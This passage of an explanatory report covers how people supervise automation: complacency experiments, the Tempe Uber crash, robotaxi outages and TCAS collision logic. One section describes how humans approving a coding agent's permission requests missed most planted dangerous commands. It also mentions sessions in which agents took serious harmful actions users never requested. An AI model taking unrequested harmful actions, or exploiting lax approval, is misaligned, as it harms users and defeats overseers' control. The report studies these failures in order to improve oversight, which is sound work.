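In another experiment, published in 2025, 192 participants had software that highlighted conflicts and near misses, software that resolved conflicts by itself, or both. The automation failed once.

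| What participants had | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | – |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

Working highlights helped people notice 23.6 seconds sooner that the other software had failed. But when the highlighting itself failed, people who had only highlighting missed the failure far more often than people with the more powerful software missed theirs. The researchers attribute this to participants letting the highlights direct their attention, so that they overlooked a conflict that wasn't highlighted. An aid that only points things out can therefore be riskier than its modest role suggests. Researchers scripted the failures in these experiments,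 none of which tested a modern learned model.

Too many false alarms cause the opposite problem. A UK controller interviewed for *Trustworthy AI* (2025) recalled a conflict tool whose warnings were false at least half the time, so controllers had to get good at weeding them out. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) finds that controllers continually judge how far to trust their colleagues, institutions and tools. Both sources suggest that experts don't simply obey their software. But controllers get almost no practice in doubting a tool that is wrong only once in a thousand warnings.

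### When a better aid lets more errors through

Suppose an aid misses one conflict between aircraft in 100, and the controller catches 80% of those it misses. Out of 1,000 conflicts, the aid misses ten, and the controller also misses two of those.

The supplier then improves the aid so that it misses five conflicts in 1,000 instead of ten. The controller has come to rely on it and catches only half of those five, so 2.5 get through. If the supplier instead cuts the misses to one in 1,000 and the controller's catch rate falls to 30%, only 0.7 get through.

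In general, the share of conflicts that gets past both is

m × (1 − d),

where m is the share the aid misses and d is the share of those that the person catches. If a new aid misses 1/k as many conflicts as the old one, complacency cancels the whole gain when

(1 − d_new) / (1 − d_old) ≥ k.

To cancel the benefit of a better aid, the person's own miss rate has to rise by at least the same factor as the aid's falls. In the example, it rises from 20% to 50%, a factor of 2.5, which outweighs a twofold improvement in the aid. A rise to 70% is a factor of 3.5, far too small to cancel a tenfold improvement. A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so a person who used to miss 20% can cancel at most a fivefold improvement. If the aid improves by more than that, the controller and the aid together miss less than before, even if the controller catches nothing.

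If traffic stays the same, small improvements are therefore the ones to worry about. But an operator might use a better aid to fit in more flights. Perrow warned that managers use new safety margins this way. If conflicts rise with the square of traffic, as they roughly do when aircraft fly random routes, 70% more traffic would cancel the whole benefit of the aid that is ten times as good.

A supplier who tests only the aid would not see how people miss its failures. The test has to include the person and last long enough for the person to get used to the aid.

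### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A person sat behind the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake. Unlike most of the failures described so far, this one involved AI, because the car used learned models to recognise objects.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians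 away from a crossing.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, because the software produced false alarms and braking suddenly for no reason is dangerous. Uber relied on the operator to act in the meantime. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

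The operator had been looking down at a phone streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators poorly and not doing enough to prevent automation complacency.

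The operator broke an obvious rule by watching a programme while driving, but Uber had made that misconduct easier. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely looked at the footage. Operators who glanced at a phone on an uneventful drive learned that doing so had no consequences.

The operator behaved as if Uber's software would cope, although it was designed to rely on the operator to step in. After the crash, Uber went back to putting two people in each car and began monitoring their attention as they drove. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

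### Approving what an AI agent does

Operators of AI agents often rely on approval instead of monitoring: the agent proposes an action and waits for someone to click "yes". This spares people from having to watch a display where little happens, but a person who sees hundreds of harmless proposals may stop reading them.

The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure does not prove that users are careless, because most of the requests are probably safe, and someone who read every one might approve just as many.

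Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study to find out whether people read the requests they approve. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. During each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

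That decline raised the testers' miss rate from 83% to 95%. By the formula above, an agent would need to propose only an eighth fewer dangerous commands to offset it. The larger problem is that the testers missed most dangerous commands from the start.

Anthropic also ran an automatic check on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers had approved 800 of those, and they blocked only six commands that the check allowed. Using both safeguards would therefore have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than the check alone. Testers caught 5% of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, well below their overall rate of 13.6%. Those commands seem to have been harder for people to catch as well, so the two safeguards were not independent.

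The testers had less reason to be careful than someone whose own work was at risk, but their catch rate of 13.6% is too low for that difference to be a reassuring explanation. Anthropic also benefits if customers let its agent run for longer without stopping. Its data from real use also suggest that manual approval misses more than the automatic check, though this evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the sessions.

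Many users had already stopped approving each action, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission requests. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on several of its plans, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Do experienced users pay less attention?

Earlier figures from Anthropic seem to conflict. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while after roughly 750 sessions the share was over 40%, which looks like growing complacency. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

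Anthropic attributes this to a change in how users supervise. Users who approve each step have little need to interrupt because they can say no, while those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. This explanation is plausible and removes the contradiction. Some of the change may also come from settings. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic noted that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so experienced users may just have changed a setting they never liked.

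Neither figure shows how well people supervise, because nobody counted the mistakes they missed. Nine interruptions in 100 steps would be good supervision if the agent made ten mistakes, but poor supervision if it made 40.

*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of conversations with coding agents, found that users interrupted Claude Code in between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to it. Much more often, they waited until it had finished and then asked for a correction, which they did after about 46% of their prompts, so they were clearly reading the results. Checking afterward is good enough for most programming, since a mistake in a draft is easy to fix. It does not protect against actions that cannot be undone, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS or a payment to the wrong account.

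### Is it rational to stop checking?

Checking takes time, and software that is nearly always right warrants less checking. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models of monitoring in which people decide what information to look at by weighing its expected value against the time and effort needed to get it. On this view, a sensible person will sometimes miss a failure, so a miss does not prove complacency.

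The argument is easy to put in numbers. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the software is wrong, d the chance that the check reveals it, L the loss if nobody notices, and c the cost of checking. Suppose a check costs $1 of an employee's time and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error costs $5,000. Checking pays if the software is wrong more than once in 4,000 decisions. If it errs once in 1,000, each $1 check saves $4 on average, but if it errs once in 10,000, the saving is 40 cents and the employee should do something else.

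The formula also explains some of the behaviour of Claude Code's users. They reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its individual requests. A programmer can judge a plan, but a long technical command may be hard to assess even for someone who reads it. When d is low, users lose little by reading carelessly because careful reading would not achieve much.

The objection is a good one, and it shows that laziness doesn't explain every missed failure. But it is a weaker defence of how people supervise in practice, partly because they rarely know p, the error rate. After 1,000 decisions without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. That is 12 times the threshold in the example, and an employee would need to see about 12,000 faultless decisions to be confident that checking was no longer worthwhile. A software update could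 then suddenly change the rate.

The 1993 experiment is also hard to explain this way. People whose automated routine was always unreliable had good reason to keep checking it, but they were in the group that did worse.

Employees who monitor automation put effort into every check, but when they miss a failure, the person harmed is usually a passenger, a customer or a pedestrian. An employee can therefore act sensibly from their own point of view and still check far too little to protect everyone else. If so, the company should not count the employee's approval as a safeguard. It has to make checking easier or more rewarding, or protect people in some other way.

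### Varying the automation

In the 1993 experiment, people noticed more failures when the automated routine's reliability kept changing, which suggests one remedy. Airlines and air traffic authorities would not make a safety aid less reliable on purpose, but they could vary how much of the work it does.

Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, designed an assistant that switches between three modes according to traffic, the controller's tasks and an estimate of the controller's readiness. This estimate could draw on signals such as brain activity or heart rate. In manual mode, the assistant only monitors and informs. In the second mode, it recommends an action and waits for the controller to confirm. In the third, it starts the task and tells the controller, who can veto it.

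The team developed the design in workshops with expert controllers but did not measure whether it helps them notice failures. It may encourage complacency, because an assistant that does more when traffic is heavy takes over just when the controller has the most other work, which was the condition for complacency in the 1993 study. The designers limit this danger by leaving the controller entirely responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

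### Planting failures

Airports insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags to keep security staff alert and measure how many of the weapons they catch. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends something similar for people who approve the actions of AI agents. The bank inserts a proposal that is materially wrong and blocks it from taking effect if the reviewer approves it. The bank should also record how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, because an agent that officially needs permission is in effect acting alone if approval is only a formality.

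Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate at which a computer fails, because operators would stop trusting it. In one study she cited, a computer aid made performance worse because operators kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. A bank that plants errors to test its reviewers can reduce the risk of losing their trust by telling them straight after each test that the error was planted. A few tests give only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

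The planted errors also need to resemble real ones. Reviewers who learn to spot an absurdly large payment may still approve a normal-sized one to the wrong supplier. Because frequent tests make people expect errors, reviewers who do well on them may catch fewer errors once the tests stop.

### Showing uncertainty

An automated aid could show how confident it is in each decision, so that people know which ones to check. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions, ten of them wrong, and marks 100 as uncertain, including eight of the wrong ones. A reviewer who checks only those 100 has time to study each one properly and might catch 90% of the errors among them, or about seven. A reviewer who skims all 1,000 might catch half the errors, or five.

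However, the two errors outside the marked group will almost certainly go unnoticed. If the aid's confidence is badly wrong, most of the errors will be outside that group. In the highlighting experiment, people who relied on the highlights likewise missed the conflict that was not highlighted.

Explaining the advice has similarly limited benefits. In the *Transparent Automated Advice* experiment, participants used an aid to choose uncrewed vehicles for missions, and some saw more of the reasoning behind its recommendations. The extra detail made them less likely to reject good advice from an unreliable aid, but it did not stop them from accepting bad advice from a reliable one, which is the harder problem for a system that usually works.

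### Keeping people active

Another approach is to give supervisors something to do. In one simulation, researchers added fictional flights to traffic that software controlled automatically. The supervisors had to guide these flights around the real ones, and reported better concentration and less boredom. These reports don't show that the supervisors would notice more failures, and the fictional flights take attention away from the real ones. The idea is most promising for quiet periods, when a supervisor would otherwise have almost nothing to do.

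A more direct method is to have people decide before they see the software's decision. This guards against bias because they have to look at the evidence, but it eliminates most of the software's intended time savings. A bank could require it for a random sample of decisions, plus any above a certain value.

The contrast between plans and permission requests suggests that AI agents should ask people fewer questions, at a level people can judge. A programmer can tell whether an agent ought to be rebuilding a database. The details still need checking, because a sensible plan to clean up a test system can include a command that deletes the live system. According to Anthropic's figures, an automatic check is much more likely than a tired person to catch that command.

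## When control has to return to people

A person who notices that the software is wrong still has to be able to take over. Most operators keep a fallback, a manual or simpler way to run the service when the automated one fails. A fallback that works well for one failure can break down when many happen at once, because the same few people have to handle them all.

### How a surge overwhelms the staff

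Suppose a company has 1,000 driverless taxis and ten remote operators who answer the cars' requests for help. Each operator clears a request in two minutes, so together they can handle 300 an hour. On a normal day the cars send about 150 an hour. If the cars send requests independently, the hourly total will rarely exceed 175, and the company appears to have plenty of staff.

Then a power cut confuses most of the cars for the same reason, and 900 requests arrive in an hour. The operators answer 300 of them, 600 are left waiting, and the last car waits two hours. In general, if requests arrive at a rate λ for T hours and the staff can clear them at a lower rate μ, the last one waits

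(λ/μ − 1) × T.

If requests exceed capacity by 10% for an hour, the wait reaches only six minutes, so a company that has coped with small surges may not realise how badly it would handle a large one. Once requests fall back to 150 an hour, clearing the backlog takes another four hours. Meanwhile, the waiting cars may block other cars, which then send requests too.

Southwest's schedulers ran into the same limit when they matched crews to aircraft by hand, and so did the NATS staff who typed in flight plans at less than a tenth of the usual rate.

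### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars drive with learned AI models, but most of their trouble during the outage came from how the company had arranged for people to help them.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and they take turns to cross. If the software cannot establish that crossing is safe, it requests confirmation from a remote assistant, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they worked in smaller outages. The assistants do not watch the cars continuously, and the software can reject their advice.

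Some traffic signals had lost power by noon. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its taxi service, that its cars had no notable problems with them for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars waited at junctions with dark signals and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

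Waymo's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the 829 cars that spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some accounts, including a summary of a later hearing by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that is the number of stops. Waymo pointed out that ordinary congestion caused some of them. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED for *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that emergency workers moved two. The city documented at least four cases in which emergency workers had to move a car.

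The blocked streets affected emergency services and public transport. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. A public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city thinks its figures are too low because staff had more urgent things to do than fill in reports, but it acknowledges that it can't easily separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

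Waymo's telephone line for emergency services should have let them bypass the overloaded queue, but it was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo had had a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers struggled to get an effective response from the same line during an emergency until the mayor texted the company.

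Reports of blocked streets peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after the robotaxi service was suspended. The suspension prevented new trips but did not move the cars already in the road, and some robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that people may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote staff handle each request separately.

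Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The 7,000 successful crossings support this, but the software and the staffing are hard to judge separately, because designing a car to ask for help whenever it is unsure is cautious only if somebody is available to answer.

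### What Waymo and California changed

Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, so its cars can cross dark junctions with fewer requests. Staff also get an alert when these requests suddenly increase. The first change is probably more valuable. In the earlier example, the company would need 30 operators to handle 900 requests an hour, but the original ten would be enough if the cars could resolve two thirds of those cases without an operator.

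However, Waymo has mostly fixed the problem it has already had. After an earthquake, cars might meet rubble, burst water mains and diverted traffic, and a blackout marker would not account for any of these. Koopman argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it would not say by how much, or for how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

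In April 2026, California's motor vehicle department adopted rules that require autonomous vehicle companies to answer emergency services within 30 seconds, and to direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an order from local officials. The rules also let the department limit the size of a fleet (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A state law that takes effect in July 2028 will require companies to have local technicians and to notify cities of system-wide failures, and will penalize companies whose cars block emergency workers for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026).

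The 30-second rule addresses the 53-minute call, but a company could meet it and still leave the car where it is. The time it takes to clear the street would better measure whether the fallback works.

### Apollo Go in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, many driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the road in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at about 8:57 pm and gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cited a traffic officer who put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. That would be about a tenth of the local fleet if it had just over 1,000 cars, as Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*.

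Police reported no injuries from the robotaxi outage in Wuhan, but some passengers stayed in their cars for nearly two hours, some because they were afraid to step into heavy traffic. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) described videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars.

Passengers' accounts of the help line differ. One passenger reached staff within seconds of pressing the emergency button, and the staff blamed a network fault, according to FintecDaily (2026), a Chinese financial news site. Another said the system cut off several emergency calls and it took more than 20 attempts to reach customer service, Ifeng (2026) reported. Both could be right if the line got busier during the evening.

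Shuzhi Yanjiushe (2026), a Chinese technology commentator, wrote that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered a safety rule that made them stop where they were. Neither Baidu nor the police have confirmed this, and by September the company had not published the cause.

| | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 20 December 2025 | 31 March 2026 |
| Trigger | Power cut | "System failure", details unpublished |
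| Scale | 1,593 stops among 829 cars | About 100 cars |
| Why cars stopped | Some waited for overloaded staff | Reportedly lost contact with servers |
| Service suspended for | About a day | About four months |

If the reported cause is right, extra staff would not have prevented the Wuhan stoppage, because the cars could not contact them. The cars needed to be able to pull over safely without outside help. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June, would require a car to choose a reasonable course of action with its own equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

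China's government stopped issuing new permits for autonomous cars after the Baidu outage, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). In early August, Baidu's Apollo Go returned to three of Wuhan's districts, away from the busiest streets.

### Do people lose the skill to take over?

Waymo's remote assistants practise their job every day, but a pilot or a crew scheduler may have to take over a task that software has done for years.

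For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and three colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered while the automation flew tended to do worse at these tasks.

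*Flying the Needles* (2016), by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, found a clearer weakness in manual control. The researchers asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach by hand in a simulator and measured how far they strayed from the correct path. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two studies are compatible because a pilot can fly acceptably but less precisely than a colleague who practises more.

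Neither study tested the same pilots before and after years of automation, so neither directly measured a decline in skill. Long-haul pilots also get little practice simply because their flights are long. Still, the results suggest that airlines should have pilots practice diagnosis and navigation as well as handling.

In an emergency, people may have to work out what has gone wrong while taking manual control. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot, which was conventional software, disconnected. The pilots did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and it hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the two co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, so this was a gap in their training rather than a skill they had lost.

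The closest thing to a measured decline in skill among AI users comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the AI arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The patients differed between the two periods and were not randomly assigned, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. The result is worrying, but one study of a visual search task cannot show how quickly a payments clerk or traffic manager would lose skill.

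AI can also stop people from acquiring a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The experiment covered only one short session, so those who used the assistant might have caught up later.

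Other evidence is self-reported. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 office workers and found that those with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. People can put less effort into a routine task without losing the ability to do it. Researchers still mostly expect, rather than observe, that modern AI erodes the skills of traffic managers, crew schedulers and bank staff.

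It is reasonable to expect manual skills to decline after automation, partly because staff leave. Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, but their successors would not have this experience. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and their replacements never do the job manually, only about 35% of the staff will have manual experience after ten years, even if nobody forgets anything.

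### Keeping a fallback usable

An operator has to decide how many people to keep available for a surge in requests for help that may never come. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If every car asked for help at once and each answer took two minutes, the last car would get its answer after 86 minutes, compared with ten minutes if there were one assistant for every five cars.

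A May version of the California law would have set that one-to-five ratio. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of the bill, cites research by Bogg and Birrell which found that one person could best supervise five to seven cars, and that people with only three interfered too much. This research is weak support for applying the ratio to Waymo's staff, because it concerned continuous monitoring and they only answer questions. The ratio would also require 600 people on duty when all 3,000 cars were out. A company could instead train other employees to help in an emergency and share staff between cities, since a power cut rarely affects several cities at once.

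Adding staff is not enough if they give bad advice under pressure. Robotaxi companies told an inquiry by US Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but his office wrote that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on that claim.

Drills can show whether a fallback works before anyone needs it. San Francisco has asked the state to require companies to test their emergency plans with public agencies, first in tabletop exercises and then on the road if an agency requests it. A drill with one stalled car tests whether staff know the procedure, but not whether there are enough of them. Drills should include hundreds of simultaneous requests, a busy telephone line and a lost network connection. Staff who normally supervise software also need regular practice doing the work without it, including diagnosing problems, which the pilots in Casner's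 study found difficult.

Someone must also have the authority to switch over early, without first finding the cause. Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes after requests surged. Suppose the company with ten operators had a rule to send no more cars into an area once the wait reached five minutes, which would happen when 25 requests were in the queue. When 900 requests arrive in an hour, the queue grows by ten a minute, so the rule would take effect after two and a half minutes. The rule would sometimes interrupt the service unnecessarily, but a short pause in one district does little harm compared with several hours of blocked streets. The rule also does not depend on staff noticing warnings, which people who monitor reliable software often miss.

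Reduced service is usually better than a complete stop. Halving the number of cars in an area roughly halves the requests to staff, who can give priority to cars that block emergency routes. NATS did something similar when it limited flights to what its staff could process. Companies have to design for this in advance, because they can't reduce service in an orderly way if cars stop wherever they happen to be or if software can only be fully on or off.

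### Can automation become too costly to switch off?

Keeping people ready to take over from an automated system costs money every year, and an operator may go long periods without needing them to do so. As staff leave and skills fade, switching off the automation becomes more expensive, which gives managers a reason to leave it running even when they suspect a fault.

Suppose a service is worth V a day and its fallback can carry a share f of it. Stopping the automation for a day costs (1 − f) × V. If p is the chance that the software has a serious fault, and L is the loss from letting a faulty system run for that day, stopping is worthwhile when

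p × L > (1 − f) × V.

If the full service is worth $1 million, a fault would cause a $2 million loss, and a fallback can carry 60% of the service, managers should stop the system once they think a fault is more than 20% likely. If the fallback can carry only 10%, they should wait until the chance exceeds 45%. A company whose fallback weakens can therefore become slower to act on a warning even if its managers are as careful as before.

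Dependence can also increase L, because a system that does more can cause more damage. If L doubled to $4 million, the threshold would fall from 45% to about 23%, close to its original level. Growing dependence makes a shutdown harder to justify only if the cost of stopping rises faster than the harm of carrying on.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, extends the worry about dependence to whole societies. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over this work, institutions have less reason to look after people's interests, and people have less power to make them do so. This can happen without any AI system seizing control. Each company automates because its competitors do, and one that keeps expensive human staff may lose its customers. Companies that profit from automation can then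 press governments not to restrict it. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that the resulting loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible.

The part about incentives fits infrastructure. NATS, for example, had little financial reason to pay for a full manual fallback. But most of the argument is a forecast, and the robotaxi cases so far count against it. The Wuhan service closed for four months. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo off its freeways after incidents in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Both shutdowns were possible because passengers could still take a taxi with a driver, a bus or their own car. If most human taxi drivers had found other work, the same decisions would have been much harder, as shutting down its flight plan software already is for NATS.

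In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are more optimistic about what institutions can do. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the speed of its effects depends more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They want institutions reformed and consider society's resilience the most neglected protection against AI's risks. On this view, people can at least partly choose how much they depend on AI, and they have time to choose carefully.

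The slow spread of autonomous agents in UK finance and the speed with which Waymo changed how its cars handle blackouts support the view that safeguards can keep up with automation. But safeguards can also fall behind. The FAA extended SMART across the country before it had finished validating the tool, and California's latest robotaxi law will take effect two and a half years after the power cut that prompted it. Even when slow adoption gives operators time to build a fallback, they still need a reason to pay for it.

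Kulveit and his co-authors are persuasive about the incentives, but less so about the outcome being irreversible. A government can require all competing operators to keep a manual service, as it requires buildings to have fire exits, so that they all bear the cost. The requirement would be most useful before the experienced staff leave, because rebuilding a workforce takes years. An operator can measure its dependence on automation by turning it off during a quiet period and recording how much of the service its staff can still provide.

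## Technical limits on automated decisions

Besides providing a fallback for when the software fails, engineers can limit which actions it may take and how large they may be, or have a simpler system take over in time to prevent harm. Some of these limits have been in daily use for decades, while others exist mainly in research papers. One of the oldest is the collision avoidance computer on most airliners, whose instructions pilots must follow even when they conflict with an air traffic controller's.

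### How TCAS keeps aircraft apart

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) acts when flow management and controllers have both failed to keep aircraft apart. It follows hand-written rules and needs no equipment on the ground. At least 25,000 aircraft carry it, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025).

TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply shows how far away the other aircraft is. TCAS then estimates the time left until the two are closest:

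time left = distance / closing speed.

Two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart would meet in 40 seconds if closing at 900 knots and in two minutes if closing at 300 knots. A warning based on distance alone would treat both cases alike.

If the time left falls below a threshold and the aircraft are also too close in altitude, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction such as "climb, climb". The threshold ranges from 15 seconds near the ground to 35 seconds at high altitude. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. The pilots fly the manoeuvre and may refuse it only if it would endanger the aircraft.

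Engineers measure the benefit of the collision avoidance system TCAS with a risk ratio, the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. In a European simulation, the ratio was 4.9%, a roughly twentyfold reduction in risk. That figure covers only the system's logic, and real pilots and equipment are less dependable. In radar recordings from the late 2010s, pilots were correctly following only 55% of initial advisories after eight seconds. The other responses were too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction. A pilot who climbs too hard may still avoid a collision, so 55% is not the success rate of TCAS. An older European study estimated more cautiously that TCAS reduces the collision risk of an aircraft fitted with it more than threefold, regardless of how many other aircraft carry it.

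The collision-avoidance system TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. In 2006 a business jet's transponder stopped working over Brazil without its crew noticing. The jet collided with a Boeing 737, although both aircraft had TCAS, and all 154 people on the Boeing died.

### ACAS X and the price of a needless alert

Many TCAS advisories occur when there is little or no danger, and pilots who get too many may stop obeying them. The successor to TCAS, ACAS X, balances the risk of a collision against the nuisance of an alert. Its version for large aircraft is called ACAS Xa.

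Engineers start with a statistical model of how aircraft move, including how likely a climbing aircraft is to level off. They assign a very high cost to a collision and a low one to an alert. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach, a method called dynamic programming. The cost of an action is

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′),

where s is the current situation, a is an action such as "climb" or "no alert", and C is the immediate cost. P is the probability that the action leads to situation s′ a moment later, and the last term is the cost of the best action available then. The computer stores the results in a table before any aircraft flies with it. In flight, ACAS Xa estimates the situation every second, looks up the cost of each action, adjusts for factors such as height above the ground, and picks the cheapest.

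Suppose engineers assign a penalty of 1,000,000 points to a collision and 100 points to an alert. An immediate alert leaves a collision risk of one in 100,000, so its expected penalty is 100 + 10 = 110. If the system waits, there is a 90% chance that the other aircraft levels off and no alert is necessary. Otherwise the system issues a late alert, which leaves a collision risk of five in 10,000 and has an expected penalty of 100 + 500 = 600. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore 10% × 600 = 60, which is lower than 110, so the system waits. If the engineers had set the collision penalty at 10,000,000, the expected penalty would be 200 for an immediate alert and 510 for waiting, and the system would alert at once.

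The safety of ACAS X thus depends on the penalties its engineers choose, as the hospital depot's stock did. These penalties have the advantage that anyone can read them and test their effects. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, notes that the geometric reasoning used in TCAS is fast but handles unpredictable aircraft movements less well than dynamic programming does.

The European simulation compared the two systems.

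| | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 4.9% | 3.7% to 4.2% |
| Advisories in 12 million flight hours | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close encounters that trigger an advisory | 97% | 85% |

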